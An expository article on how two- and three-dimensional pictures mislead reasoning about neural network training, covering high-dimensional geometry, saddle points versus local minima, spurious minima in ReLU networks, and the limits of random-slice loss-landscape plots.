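# Where low-dimensional geometric intuition has misled reasoning about neural networks

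## How space with many dimensions differs from the space we can draw

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. It turns one list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, into another, such as a score for each kind of object the photograph might contain. Small image classifiers have around a million weights, and large language models have billions.

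When reasoning about neural networks, researchers often treat a list of numbers as the coordinates of a point and describe the space of all such points in terms of hills, valleys, distances, boundaries and clusters. Nobody can draw a space with a million dimensions, so their pictures have two or three, and some well-known conclusions about networks turned out to depend on features that only the pictures had. Blum, Hopcroft and Kannan warn in their textbook *Foundations of Data Science* that intuition from two or three dimensions can be "surprisingly off the mark" in high ones.

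Most of the pictures concern training, the process that sets the weights. Engineers start from random weights and measure how badly the network does on a set of examples with a single number, the loss. Li, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, write it as

L(θ) = (1/m) Σ ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ),

where θ is the complete list of weights, m is the number of examples, and ℓ is the network's error on example xᵢ, whose correct answer is yᵢ. Training then proceeds by gradient descent. A computer works out the gradient, which is a list of slopes with one entry for each weight, and moves every weight a little way against its slope. It repeats this many thousands of times, usually estimating the slopes from a small random batch of examples. The gradient points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so each step goes in roughly the direction in which it falls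 fastest.

### Three spaces and three kinds of picture

Weight space has one dimension for each weight, so each point in it is a complete network. The loss assigns a height to every point in weight space, and these heights form the loss surface, or loss landscape. Input space has one dimension for each number in an input, so each point in it is one input, such as an image. Activation space has one dimension for each value the network computes at a given intermediate layer. Each input produces one point there, whose position depends on the network.

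ResNet-56, a standard small image classifier, has 855,770 weights and takes colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. Its weight space therefore has 855,770 dimensions and its input space has 3,072. A valley in the weight space is a collection of networks, while a cluster in one of its activation spaces is a collection of images as one particular network represents them. The two are easy to confuse in conversation because drawings show both networks and images as dots.

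Pictures of these spaces come in three kinds, and they deserve very different amounts of trust.

A slice is a plot of a function restricted to a line or a plane. To make one, Li and colleagues pick a trained network θ* and two directions δ and η in weight space, and plot L(θ* + αδ + βη) for a grid of values of α and β. Every height in the plot is the true loss of an actual network, but the plot omits the loss everywhere off the plane. If the surface curves downward somewhere in the slice, it curves downward in the full space too. However, Li and colleagues caution that a slice that looks like a smooth bowl does not prove that the whole surface is one. Similarly, although a ridge across a slice is real, there may be a way round it through one of the other 855,768 dimensions.

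Böttcher and Wheeler (2022), in *Visualizing High-Dimensional Loss Landscapes with Hessian Directions*, measured how badly a slice can mislead. They built a test function with a saddle, a level point from which the surface rises in some directions and falls in others. Theirs had well over a thousand dimensions, and rather more of them rose than fell. They then cut 10,000 slices through it in random directions. Only about 0.5% of the slices looked like a saddle. Nearly all the rest looked like the bottom of a bowl, because a random direction contains a little of every dimension, so the curvature along it is a kind of average, and the average was upward. (Böttcher and Wheeler call these plots "projections", as many papers do.)

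In the stricter sense, a projection is a plot of points that keeps only two or three of their coordinates. Discarding coordinates never moves points farther apart, so points that are far apart in a projection really are far apart, but points that coincide in it may be separated by any distance. How accurate the picture is depends on which directions are kept. Principal component analysis, a standard method, keeps the directions in which the data spread out most, and the picture is a fair one if two or three directions contain most of the spread. Randomly chosen directions do much worse. By a result in Vershynin's *High-Dimensional Probability* (2025), a projection onto a random plane typically preserves a fraction √(2/n) of a vector's length in n dimensions, which is 0.14% for a million dimensions. When Li and colleagues projected the path of a network during training onto two random directions,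 almost none of the movement was visible.

A schematic is drawn by hand to convey an idea and contains no measurements. The most familiar one in machine learning shows a hiker walking downhill through mountains in search of the lowest valley. Douglas Orr's 2023 essay *The Loss Landscape* acknowledges that position corresponds to the weights, altitude to the loss and steepness to the gradient, and that the analogy even makes sense of momentum, a common refinement of gradient descent in which a step partly continues the one before. But Orr objects to the drawing's suggestion of a long trek down a twisting valley between impassable mountains, and suspects that training is closer to a shortish trip through a very large number of fairly simple dimensions.

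Mathematicians use schematics too, but more carefully. Take an n-dimensional cube whose coordinates all run from −1 to 1. The centres of its faces are at distance 1 from its middle, but its corners are at distance √n, which is 100 in 10,000 dimensions. Wegner (2021), in *Lecture Notes on High-Dimensional Data*, draws this cube as an ordinary square, as a shape with protruding corners, and as a square with its volume gathered near the surface. He reminds students that all three are pictures of a two-dimensional cube and that each illustrates a different effect. This caution seems right, because a schematic can help explain a claim we already have reason to believe, but it isn't evidence for that claim.

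### Where the volume is

Most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies near its surface. Shrinking a shape by a factor t in n dimensions multiplies its volume by tⁿ, so a ball shrunk to 99% of its radius keeps 0.99ⁿ of its volume. That is 98% for a disc on paper but about 0.004% for n = 1,000, so a point chosen at random from a 1,000-dimensional ball is almost certain to be in the outermost 1% of the radius. The outer layer containing half the volume also gets thinner as the dimension grows. Klartag (2025), in *Isoperimetric inequalities in high-dimensional convex sets*, shows that at least half of the volume of a ball of radius 1 lies within a distance 1/n of the surface.

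Gaussian vectors in high dimensions also have nearly equal lengths, even though no boundary confines them. A Gaussian vector is a list of n numbers, each drawn independently from the bell curve with average 0 and variance 1. The square of its length is the sum of the squares of its coordinates. Each square is 1 on average, so the sum is about n and the length is about √n. Because the squares fluctuate independently, their fluctuations largely cancel, and the sum typically differs from n by only about √(2n). The length therefore typically differs from √n by about 0.7, however large n is. Wegner checked this by simulating 100 random vectors at a time. Their average length was 10.10 in 100 dimensions, 100.03 in 10,000 and 1,000.03 in a million, and the variance of the length stayed near 0.5 in all three cases.

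In high dimensions, almost all samples from a standard Gaussian lie in a thin shell at radius about √n, where n is the number of dimensions. In the familiar one-dimensional bell curve, most samples fall near the peak. The density in high dimensions is also highest at the origin, but there is so little volume nearby that samples practically never land there. The distances between samples are also close to a single value, about √(2n), so in a large random sample every point is about equally far from every other.

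In a space with many dimensions, almost any two directions picked at random are nearly perpendicular. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. To find its typical size for two random directions, we can turn the coordinate system so that one of them lies along the first axis. The cosine is then the first coordinate of the other vector, taken to have length 1. The squares of that vector's n coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry they all have the same average, so each averages 1/n. The typical size of the cosine is therefore about 1/√n. At n = 1,000 that is 0.032, which corresponds to an angle about two degrees from perpendicular. A drawing doesn't show this effect because a sheet of paper has only two mutually perpendicular directions.

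The last fact is about regions of a sphere. Take a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, and let A be any part of it that covers at least half of the surface. A can be one solid piece or a million scattered fragments. Now enlarge A by adding every point within a small distance ε of it, and call the result A_ε. The isoperimetric inequality on the sphere states that, among all regions with a given share of the surface, a round cap grows the least when enlarged in this way. A cap that covers half of the surface is a hemisphere, H. If σ(A) denotes the share of the surface that A covers, then

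σ(A) ≥ 1/2 implies σ(A_ε) ≥ σ(H_ε) ≥ 1 − C·exp(−c·ε²·n),

where C and c are positive constants that depend on neither A nor n. On an ordinary globe, enlarging a hemisphere by a tenth of the radius raises its share from 50% to 55%. In 1,000 dimensions the same enlargement raises it to about 99.9%. Every other region that covers half of the sphere grows at least as much, so almost every point of a high-dimensional sphere is close to it.

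Mathematicians call this family of effects concentration of measure. One consequence is that any quantity that varies smoothly over the sphere is nearly constant over most of it. Let A be the half of the sphere on which the quantity is at or below its median. Nearly every point is within a short distance of A, so the quantity is at most slightly above the median at nearly every point. The same argument from the other half shows that it is at most slightly below the median at nearly every point.

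The four quantities change with dimension as follows.

| Dimensions | Share of a ball within 99% of its radius | Length of a Gaussian vector, about | Typical cosine of two random directions | Share of a sphere within 0.1 of a hemisphere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 1.4 | 0.71 | 53% |
| 3 | 97% | 1.7 | 0.58 | 55% |
| 100 | 37% | 10 | 0.10 | 84% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 32 | 0.032 | 99.9% |
| 7 billion | effectively 0 | 84,000 | 0.000012 | effectively 100% |

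### Random steps and worst-case steps

The fact about angles is probably the most useful of these for reasoning about networks, because it determines how much a change to the weights matters.

Even for a function as simple as the sum of 7 billion weights, the effect of changing every weight by one millionth depends heavily on the signs of the changes. If all the changes are upward, the sum rises by 7,000. If a coin toss decides each sign, the changes almost cancel, and the sum typically moves by √(7 billion) millionths, or about 0.084. The first step has about 84,000 times the effect of the second, although both have the same length, because length depends only on the squares of the changes.

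The same ratio holds for every linear function f(w) = g₁w₁ + … + gₙwₙ, where g is a fixed list of coefficients. A step of length r at an angle φ to g changes the output by r·|g|·cos φ, where |g| is the length of g. The worst-case direction, which changes the function most for a given step length, lies along g, so its cosine is 1. A direction drawn uniformly at random has a typical (root-mean-square) cosine of 1/√n. The ratio is therefore √n, or about 84,000 for n = 7 billion. Using the average absolute change instead gives about 105,000. For a function of two weights, √n is only 1.4, so people who reason from drawings have little reason to distinguish worst-case directions from random ones.

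A real loss is approximately linear over a short enough step, with the gradient in place of g. The "worst-case" direction is worst for someone who wants the output to stay the same, but best for someone training the network, because gradient descent uses it with the sign reversed. A network can therefore tolerate random noise in its weights and yet change its behaviour completely after a much shorter step chosen by training. Testing it with random disturbances reveals little about how it would respond to a deliberate one.

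### Two opposite errors

Most of the mistakes that people make with these pictures fall into one of two groups.

One mistake is to assume that features of a drawing carry over to high dimensions. In a drawing, a walker in a hollow can try only the compass directions, and is stuck if they all lead up. A wall drawn across the page separates the left side from the right. A dot in the middle of a blob looks like a typical member of the blob. These inferences are sound for the picture, but each needs a new argument in a space with a million dimensions, where there are a million independent directions to try and almost all random members of the blob are at its edge.

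The opposite error, the random-direction assumption, is to apply theorems about high-dimensional space to a trained network as if its updates, data or mistakes pointed in directions unrelated to its structure. This error is harder to spot because the person making it is usually correcting someone else's naive picture and can cite real mathematics.

The argument for the length of a Gaussian vector relied on the coordinates being independent, so that their fluctuations cancel, and the argument for the cosine relied on symmetry, since no direction was special. Without these premises, the results can fail. If all n coordinates of a vector are copies of a single Gaussian number z, each coordinate has the same distribution as before, but the length is now √n·|z|. This is often less than half of √n and sometimes more than twice as much, so the vectors no longer concentrate in a thin shell. Any two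 such vectors also point in either the same direction or opposite directions, however many dimensions there are.

Real cases lie somewhere between, and two formulas in Vershynin's book can be used to estimate the typical cosine for them. Take a random vector with average zero, and let λ₁, …, λₙ be its variances along its principal directions. Its squared length is on average Σλᵢ, and the squared scalar product of two independent draws is on average Σλᵢ². Since the squared scalar product equals the squared cosine times both squared lengths, the typical cosine is roughly √(Σλᵢ²) / Σλᵢ. If the variance is the same in all n directions, this gives 1/√n again. If the data live in 10,000 dimensions but spread evenly over only 20 directions, it gives 1/√20, or about 0.22, whereas using n = 10,000 would give 0.01. The typical cosine therefore depends on how many directions the data actually use. Vershynin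 notes that a few directions often capture most of the variation in real data, and concedes that independent coordinates are "not always realistic".

A trained network is likely to break the premises. Before training, it satisfies them fairly well because engineers usually draw the initial weights independently at random. Each training step then moves all the weights together, along a gradient that depends on the current weights and the examples. The examples are also structured, since neighbouring pixels tend to be alike and some words tend to follow others. The gradient of the loss is far from a random direction, because it is by definition the direction in which the loss increases fastest.

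Even a slight departure from a random direction can matter. Suppose that an update to a network with 7 billion weights has a cosine of just 0.01 with the direction that most affects some behaviour. The angle between them is 89.4 degrees, which would look perpendicular in any drawing. The update still changes the behaviour more than 800 times as much as a typical random step of the same length. Anyone who argues that a certain kind of update is "basically random" with respect to some behaviour therefore needs to know the cosine to within a few parts in 100,000, and it is hard to see how they could without measuring it.

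Levin (2026) makes this assumption in a recent philosophy paper, *Epistemology of Generative AI*. He states the shell theorem correctly, for vectors with independent normal coordinates, and illustrates it by comparing 3 dimensions with 500. He then concludes that classification by proximity stops working in the spaces where generative models operate. But a model learns its representations of words and documents rather than drawing each coordinate independently from a normal distribution, and search systems routinely find relevant documents by looking for the nearest ones in such spaces. Levin also argues that learned representations lie on structured surfaces within the larger space. If so, their coordinates lack the independence that his conclusion about distance requires.

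The isoperimetric inequality depends on symmetry in a less obvious way. It holds for every region A, however irregular, but its measure of size, σ, weights all parts of the sphere equally. Photographs occupy a tiny and very uneven part of the space of all possible pixel values, so a statement that is true of 99.9% of the points on a sphere may not be true of any photograph. This matters a good deal for attempts to explain adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a network misclassify them.

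## Getting trapped in a local minimum

The simplest drawing of a loss surface plots the loss as a bumpy curve against a single weight. A ball released at a random point on the curve rolls into the nearest dip and stays there, even if a much deeper dip is two bumps away.

The drawing suggests the following argument about training. A local minimum is a point lower than everything nearby. In a convex function, where a straight line between two points on the graph never passes below the graph, every local minimum is as low as the function gets. The loss of a neural network is not convex, so it presumably has many poor local minima, where the loss is much higher than the best value available. Gradient descent uses only the slope at its current point, so it will stop in one of them.

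LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) recall in a review for *Nature* that most of the machine-learning community had abandoned neural networks by the late 1990s, and that people commonly expected gradient descent to get stuck in poor local minima. There was some evidence for this expectation. Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2014) point out in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks* that the networks of the late 1980s and early 1990s were small and their training was unreliable, which helped to push researchers towards methods with convex losses. According to LeCun and colleagues, however, large networks nearly always reach solutions of very similar quality, whatever weights they start from.

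### The coin-flip argument

A drawing of the loss as a curve over one weight gives the wrong impression of critical points, the places where the loss levels off. Such a curve almost always levels off at the top of a bump or the bottom of a dip, so about half of its critical points are minima. With more weights, a critical point can also be a saddle, where some directions still lead downhill.

Near a critical point θ*, the slope is zero and the loss depends on the curvatures:

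L(θ* + Δ) ≈ L(θ*) + ½ Σ λᵢΔᵢ².

Here the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, and Δᵢ is the distance moved along the i-th principal direction. The point is a local minimum if every λᵢ is positive, but if even one is negative, the function decreases along the corresponding direction.

Suppose each curvature is equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of the others. The chance that all n are positive is then 2⁻ⁿ, which is a half for one weight, a quarter for two, and less than 1 in 10^257,000 for the 855,770 weights of ResNet-56. Under this assumption, almost every critical point of a large network is a saddle.

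Biologists had a version of this dispute first. Sewall Wright pictured evolution as a population climbing a landscape whose height is fitness, where it might get stuck on a low peak. The peaks become minima if the landscape is turned upside down. R. A. Fisher objected on grounds of dimension, and Wright conceded in a 1931 letter to him that extra dimensions improve the chance of "a continuously upward path from one point to another". The next year Wright nonetheless published a two-dimensional contour map of peaks and valleys, while acknowledging that the real landscape would need about 9,000 dimensions. The map became hugely influential. Fisher's objection didn't settle the matter. A recent review, *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory*, still treats the trapping of populations on local peaks as a central question.

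The coin-flip argument also doesn't show that gradient descent will avoid bad minima. It suggests that only a tiny share of critical points are minima, but there can be so many critical points that the number of minima is still enormous. Gradient descent doesn't pick critical points at random either, since it moves away from saddles and into minima. The loss at those minima is what matters for training, and it can't be inferred from how rare they are among critical points.

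### Random surfaces

A more sophisticated version replaces the coins with a random matrix. If the entries of a symmetric matrix are random Gaussian numbers, its eigenvalues are not independent. They behave like electric charges on a line, which repel one another while an outside force holds them near zero. Making them all positive means squeezing the whole crowd onto one half of the line against the repulsion of every pair, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of dimensions, N. Dean and Majumdar, in *Large Deviations of Extreme Eigenvalues of Random Matrices*, calculated the chance for large N as roughly

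P(all λᵢ > 0) ≈ exp(−(ln 3 / 4)·N²) = 3^(−N²/4).

Even for a two-by-two matrix, the chance is about 15%, compared with 25% for two coins. For N = 100, the chance is about 10⁻¹¹⁹³ by this formula, compared with about 10⁻³⁰ for the coins.

A matrix drawn without regard to the height of the surface is a poor model of a critical point, so the random-matrix calculation is weaker evidence against local minima than it looks. Bray and Dean (2006), in *The statistics of critical points of Gaussian fields on large-dimensional spaces*, studied a Gaussian random field, a smooth random surface whose statistics are the same at every place and in every direction. On such a surface, height and curvature are correlated, and low places tend to curve upward. As the height falls, the whole distribution of eigenvalues shifts in the positive direction without changing shape. This shift is far less improbable than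 squeezing all the eigenvalues onto the positive side. Minima therefore make up about e⁻ᴺ of all critical points, or 10⁻⁴³ for N = 100, which is much closer to the coin-flip figure than to the random-matrix one.

The same slide determines how many directions lead down from a critical point of a given height. At the average height of the surface, half of them do. Below a certain threshold height, typical critical points are minima. Bray and Dean's equations imply that a critical point halfway up from the threshold to the average typically has about 20% of its directions leading down, and one a tenth of the way up has about 2%. A critical point high on the surface therefore almost certainly has many directions leading down. This is a much better argument than the coin flips, because it connects the kind of critical point to the loss.

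Whether every minimum is nearly as low as the lowest point anywhere depends on the size of the region considered, because a larger region has more chances to contain an exceptionally deep point. In *Landscape k-complexity of isotropic centered Gaussian fields*, Azaïs and Delmas (2025) found three regimes, depending on how fast the region's volume grows with the dimension. In one, the average number of critical points shrinks exponentially. In another, above a critical level, the numbers of minima and of saddles with any fixed number of downward directions all grow exponentially. Only in the third are the critical points sorted into layers by height and number of downward directions. This layering therefore isn't guaranteed even for random surfaces, and a network's loss surface is not a random surface.

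### Measurements on networks

The oldest relevant result about actual networks needs no randomness at all. Baldi and Hornik proved in 1989 that a network with one hidden layer and purely linear units has no poor local minima: apart from the best solution, its critical points are all saddles. The smallest example has two weights, a and b, which multiply an input one after the other. If the correct output is the input itself, the loss for an input of 1 is

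L(a, b) = ½(ab − 1)².

The loss ½(ab − 1)² is zero at (a, b) = (1, 1) and (−1, −1) but ½ at the midpoint between them, so it isn't convex. Its gradient is zero only where ab = 1, where the loss is also zero, and at (0, 0), which is a saddle point with curvatures +1 and −1. The surface therefore has no poor local minimum, and high dimension can't be the reason, because there are only two parameters. Inferring that a surface is full of traps because it isn't convex is invalid even for surfaces we can draw.

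Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, tested Bray and Dean's prediction on networks with nonlinear units. They used small networks and shrank images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (photographs) to 10 by 10 pixels so that they could compute the Hessian exactly. To find critical points of every kind, they used Newton's method, which divides each part of a step by the curvature in that direction and so moves towards saddles as readily as towards minima. For MNIST they ran 200 searches, half starting near points along 20 training runs and half at random weights. For CIFAR-10 they trained 100 networks for between 10 and 300 passes through the data and started a search from each network's final weights.

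The share of downward directions rose steadily with the training error, as it does on a random surface. But the eigenvalues did not have the semicircular distribution that the theory of random surfaces predicts. Many were near zero, so the surface around the critical points was almost flat in many directions.

Flatness matters because a saddle can hold up training for a long time without being a trap. Along a downward direction with curvature −κ, gradient descent with step size s multiplies the distance from the saddle by 1 + sκ at each step. With s = 0.1, growing from a distance of 0.001 to a distance of 1 takes about 70 steps if κ = 1, but about 6,900 if κ = 0.01. Someone watching the loss would see it stop falling and might well conclude that the network had reached a minimum. (A plot of the surface might not help, since, as Böttcher and Wheeler showed, saddles often look like minima in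 random slices.)

Dauphin and colleagues saw such a stall in a network with seven hidden layers, trained to compress and reconstruct digits. Ordinary gradient descent stopped improving at an error of 1.0. They then switched to a modified Newton's method that ignores the sign of each curvature when it sets the step length, which lets it move quickly away from saddles. The error fell to 0.57, below the previous record of 0.69, so gradient descent had not been stuck in a minimum. People were right that gradient descent could stall, but the bumpy curve had led them to misdiagnose the cause.

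Choromanska and colleagues tried to explain why the minima themselves are harmless in large networks. They worked with rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which output their weighted input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The output of a ReLU network is a sum over all paths from an input to the output, and each path that is switched on contributes its input multiplied by the weights along the way. After several simplifications the loss takes the form

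L(w) = Λ^(−(H−1)/2) Σ X_{i₁…i_H} w_{i₁}⋯w_{i_H},

where H is the number of layers of weights, Λ is a measure of the network's size, the X are independent Gaussian numbers, and the weights lie on a sphere. Physicists know this as the energy of a spherical spin glass, a model of a disordered magnet, and they had already worked out its critical points. For large Λ, almost all critical points with only a few downward directions lie in a narrow band of low loss. The lowest layer of the band contains only minima, the next adds saddles with one way down, and so on. Minima greatly outnumber saddles within the band. Gradient descent does end up in local minima in this model, but it hardly matters which one.

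Their experiments fit the idea reasonably well. They trained 1,000 networks at each of five sizes, from 25 to 500 hidden units, on shrunken images of digits. Poor solutions were a serious problem in the small networks, and the spread of losses narrowed as the networks grew. In the networks they examined, training ended at minima or at saddles where only about 1% of directions led down. The correlation between a network's loss on the training examples and its loss on new ones fell from 0.76 to 0.41 as the networks grew, so there was less to gain from finding the lowest point.

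The derivation is much weaker than the experiments. In a network with one output and 25 hidden units, each pixel feeds 25 paths, and the model replaces the pixel's value on those paths with 25 unrelated random numbers. It also assumes that paths are active at random, although whether a path is active depends on the weights and the image. This is the random-direction assumption again, since it removes the structure that training creates. Choromanska and colleagues call some of their assumptions "possibly unrealistic", and *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions* (Baskerville, Keating and colleagues, 2020), which extends the analysis beyond ReLUs, describes them as very strong. LeCun and colleagues were more confident in *Nature*, writing that recent results "strongly suggest that local minima are not a serious issue in general".

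### Minima that survive in high dimensions

Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, found a simple case in which the general claim fails. They took a target network that adds up the outputs of k ReLUs, and trained a second network with n ReLUs to imitate it on Gaussian inputs. The loss is

L(w) = E[½(Σᵢ max(0, wᵢ·x) − Σⱼ max(0, vⱼ·x))²],

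where the vⱼ are the target's weight vectors, all perpendicular and of length 1, and E denotes the average over inputs x. When n = k, the second network can copy the target exactly and reach a loss of zero.

Safran and Shamir proved that when a network with k units is trained to match a target network with k units, the loss surface has spurious minima (local minima that are not global) for every k from 6 to 20. They ran gradient descent until it nearly stopped, then used a computer to calculate rigorous bounds on the slope, the curvatures and the approximation error, which guaranteed that an actual local minimum was nearby. In the smallest example, five of the network's six units nearly match five of the target's. The sixth points largely away from the remaining target unit, the other five partly compensate for it, and any small change makes the fit worse.

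The table gives the share of 1,000 runs that ended in a spurious minimum.

| ReLUs in the target | Weights when n = k | Stuck with n = k | Stuck with one extra ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 36 | 0.3% | none found |
| 10 | 100 | 34.6% | 0.1% |
| 15 | 225 | 80.3% | 10.1% |
| 19 | 361 | 93.4% | 49.1% |

In the table, gradient descent gets stuck more often as the weight space gains dimensions. At k = 20, with 400 weights, only about 1 critical point in 10¹²⁰ would be a minimum under the coin-flip argument, but gradient descent got stuck at a minimum in 94% of runs.

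Making the inputs longer doesn't remove the spurious minima either. If each input has d numbers instead of k, the network has more weights, but Safran and Shamir showed that padding the old minimum with zeros gives a minimum of the larger network, however large d is. When d is large, random vectors are nearly perpendicular and nearly equal in length, and Safran and Shamir used this to show that almost every randomly chosen target of these sizes gives a surface with spurious minima.

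However, the loss at these minima is fairly low. The minima found for k = 20 had an average loss of 0.033, about 99% lower than the loss of about 3.4 for a network that always outputs the target's average value. The result refutes the claim that local minima disappear in high dimensions, but it is much weaker evidence against the claim that the minima gradient descent finds are usually good enough.

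Safran and Shamir found no spurious minima in networks of up to 20 ReLUs when the networks had at least two more units than they needed. *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2022) proves that adding one or two units turns several infinite families of these minima into saddles. Lengthening the inputs can add any number of dimensions without adding a direction that lowers the loss, whereas one extra unit may add such a direction. The effect depends on whether the new dimensions let the network reduce its remaining error, not just on how many there are.

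This seems to be a better explanation than the coin flips for why large networks train, since engineers usually give them far more weights than they need to fit the training examples. Safran and Shamir cite other proofs, going back to 1991, that networks have no spurious minima when they are large enough relative to their data. But the proofs cover simplified networks, and the 2022 work on annihilation still calls the success of gradient descent an outstanding question. Theorists have also grown more cautious about the comparison with magnets. *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (2023) notes that researchers have more recently stopped trying to derive real networks from spin glasses, and use spin-glass-like surfaces as a convenient setting for studying gradient descent in many dimensions.

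## Two-dimensional plots of the loss surface and of training paths

The proofs about local minima cover simplified networks, so researchers have also plotted slices of the loss surfaces of real networks and the paths training takes.

### Making a loss plot

To make a slice L(θ* + αδ + βη), researchers usually fill the direction vectors δ and η with Gaussian random numbers, rescale them, and compute the loss on a grid of values for α and β, often between −1 and 1. Each point on the grid is a different network, so measuring the loss on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 for a 100 by 100 grid means classifying 500 million images.

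The rescaling is necessary because very different weights can produce the same outputs. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves the outputs unchanged. With the two-weight loss ½(ab − 1)², the points (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) likewise give identical outputs and a loss of zero. But adding 0.1 to each weight raises the loss to 0.022 at the first point and to 0.52 at the second, so a plot without rescaling would make the second network look more than 20 times as sensitive.

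Li and colleagues solved this with filter normalization. A filter is the group of weights that feeds one unit, which in an image classifier typically detects one small pattern. For each filter θ_f, they take the random numbers d that belong to it and rescale them to the filter's own length:

d ← d · |θ_f| / |d|.

In the two-weight example, this means changing each weight by the same percentage. A 10% increase moves (1, 1) to (1.1, 1.1) and (10, 0.1) to (11, 0.11), and the loss is 0.022 in both cases. Without the rescaling, Li and colleagues could reverse which of two networks looked sharper by turning on weight decay, a training option that keeps weights small.

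With filter normalization, the random vector added to each filter at α = 1 is as long as the filter itself, so a network at the edge of the plot is about half noise. The plot therefore shows how quickly a trained network's loss rises with the amount of random noise in its weights. This is useful to know, but it is much narrower than the shape of the loss surface.

### Smooth bowls and chaotic surfaces

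The best-known plots by Li and colleagues compare networks with and without skip connections. A skip connection adds the input of a block of layers to the block's output, so information can bypass the block. Li and colleagues trained ResNets with 20, 56 and 110 layers on CIFAR-10, along with versions of the same networks without skip connections.

At 20 layers, the plots with and without skip connections looked much alike. At 56 layers, the plot without skip connections had large bumps and large areas where the downhill direction did not point towards the trained network, and the 110-layer plot was worse. With skip connections, the contours stayed smooth at every depth, and the region of lowest loss had almost the same size and shape at 110 layers as at 20. Giving each layer more filters also removed the visible irregularities.

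Li and colleagues inferred that the loss surface of a trainable network has a large, nearly convex region around the minimum and is chaotic only at higher losses. In the smooth plots, the nearly convex region extends up to a loss of 4 or more, and a newly initialized network typically has a loss below 2.5. Training would then start inside that region and might never reach the chaotic part. In a deep network without skip connections, training would start in the chaotic part, where the slopes don't show which way the minimum lies. In support, they report that they could not train a 156-layer network without skip connections, even with very small steps.

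The contrast between the plots is real, but the inference about where training starts is more doubtful because the initial weights are not in the plotted plane. A point in the plane with a loss of 2.5 is a trained network with noise added to its weights. An untrained network with the same loss may lie where the loss surface has a quite different shape. The plots establish that, among these architectures, the ones that tolerate noise better are also easier to train.

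### Saddles that look like minima

Calling a surface nearly convex on the evidence of a random slice has another problem, because a slice averages curvatures. Böttcher and Wheeler worked out what it averages. If we turn the coordinate system so that its axes lie along the principal directions, the curvature along a random line is

c = Σ λᵢηᵢ²,

where the λᵢ are the curvatures of the full surface and the ηᵢ are independent Gaussian numbers. Each ηᵢ² has average 1 and variance 2. The curvature of the slice therefore has average Σλᵢ, the sum of all the curvatures, and standard deviation √(2Σλᵢ²). Filter normalization makes some weights count for more than others, but the result is still a kind of average.

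At a saddle with 1,000 curvatures of +1 and 900 of −1, the curvature along a random direction with independent standard normal components averages 100, with a standard deviation of √3,800, or about 62. Zero is 1.6 standard deviations below the average, so about 95% of random lines through the saddle curve upward, even though the surface curves downward in 47% of the dimensions.

A plane gives the saddle a slightly better chance of showing up, because the curvature varies with direction inside the plane and only one direction has to lead down. With many curvatures of similar size, the share of random planes that show a saddle is approximately

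exp(−S² / 4Q) / √2,

where S is the sum of the curvatures and Q is the sum of their squares. The table applies these formulas to three saddles.

| Curvatures of +1 | Curvatures of −1 | Sum | Random lines that curve upward | Random planes that show a saddle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 50% | 71% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 95% | 19% |
| 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 99.96% | 0.3% |

The saddle in the last row comes from the formula for Böttcher and Wheeler's test function. The predicted 0.3% is close to the 0.5% they counted.

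Saddles in trained networks can look like minima too. Böttcher and Wheeler trained a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10 and computed the largest and smallest curvatures of the loss where training ended. These were 5,007.9 and −16.4, so the point was a saddle, but it looked like a minimum in random slices. DenseNet-121, an image classifier with 6,956,298 weights, had curvatures from −109.1 to 1,937.5, and its random slices also looked like a minimum.

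Li and colleagues had anticipated the problem, and checked for it by mapping the ratio of the most negative curvature to the most positive across their plots. The ratio was small in the smooth-looking areas, and for a DenseNet it stayed below 1% over a large region. This is good evidence that the slices left out no strong downward curvature, but not that the loss is convex there. The ratio for Böttcher and Wheeler's ResNet-56 is only 0.3%, and gradient descent could still follow the downward-curving direction. With a step size of 0.0004, about the largest that is stable along the steepest direction, a displacement along the downward-curving one would grow a thousandfold in roughly 1,060 steps, which is less than three passes through CIFAR-10 with batches of 128 images.

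Böttcher and Wheeler recommend slicing instead along the Hessian's principal directions of most positive and most negative curvature. The full Hessian of ResNet-56 has more than 700 billion entries, but these directions can be found without writing it out. Multiplying the Hessian by a vector takes about as much computation as a few gradient calculations, and doing so repeatedly gives the direction whose curvature is largest in absolute value. Subtracting that curvature from each diagonal entry of the Hessian and repeating the procedure gives the direction at the other end of the range.

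Both networks' saddles were visible in these plots. For DenseNet-121, moving 0.2 along the downward direction reduced the training loss by more than a factor of ten. The loss on new images was large at that point, so finding it had no immediate practical use. A Hessian slice is also unrepresentative, because it shows the two most extreme directions out of seven million.

Random slices are still good for estimating the sum of the curvatures, because their curvature equals this sum on average. Böttcher and Wheeler fitted parabolas to the loss along short random lines and averaged the results. On two test functions, where the true sums were 0 and 600, the estimates converged about as fast as those of a standard method that uses Hessian-vector products.

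### The straight line from start to finish

A simpler plot avoids random directions altogether. It shows the loss along the straight line from the initial weights θ₀ to the trained weights θ_T:

f(α) = L((1 − α)θ₀ + αθ_T), for α from 0 to 1.

Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe (2014), in *Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems*, made such plots for seven successful models, including image classifiers and a language model. In most of the plots, the loss fell smoothly all the way. But a convolutional network had a low, wide bump near the start, and one generative model had a poor local minimum on the line, which the actual training path went around. They concluded that gradient descent succeeds on these tasks because the tasks are "relatively easy to optimize".

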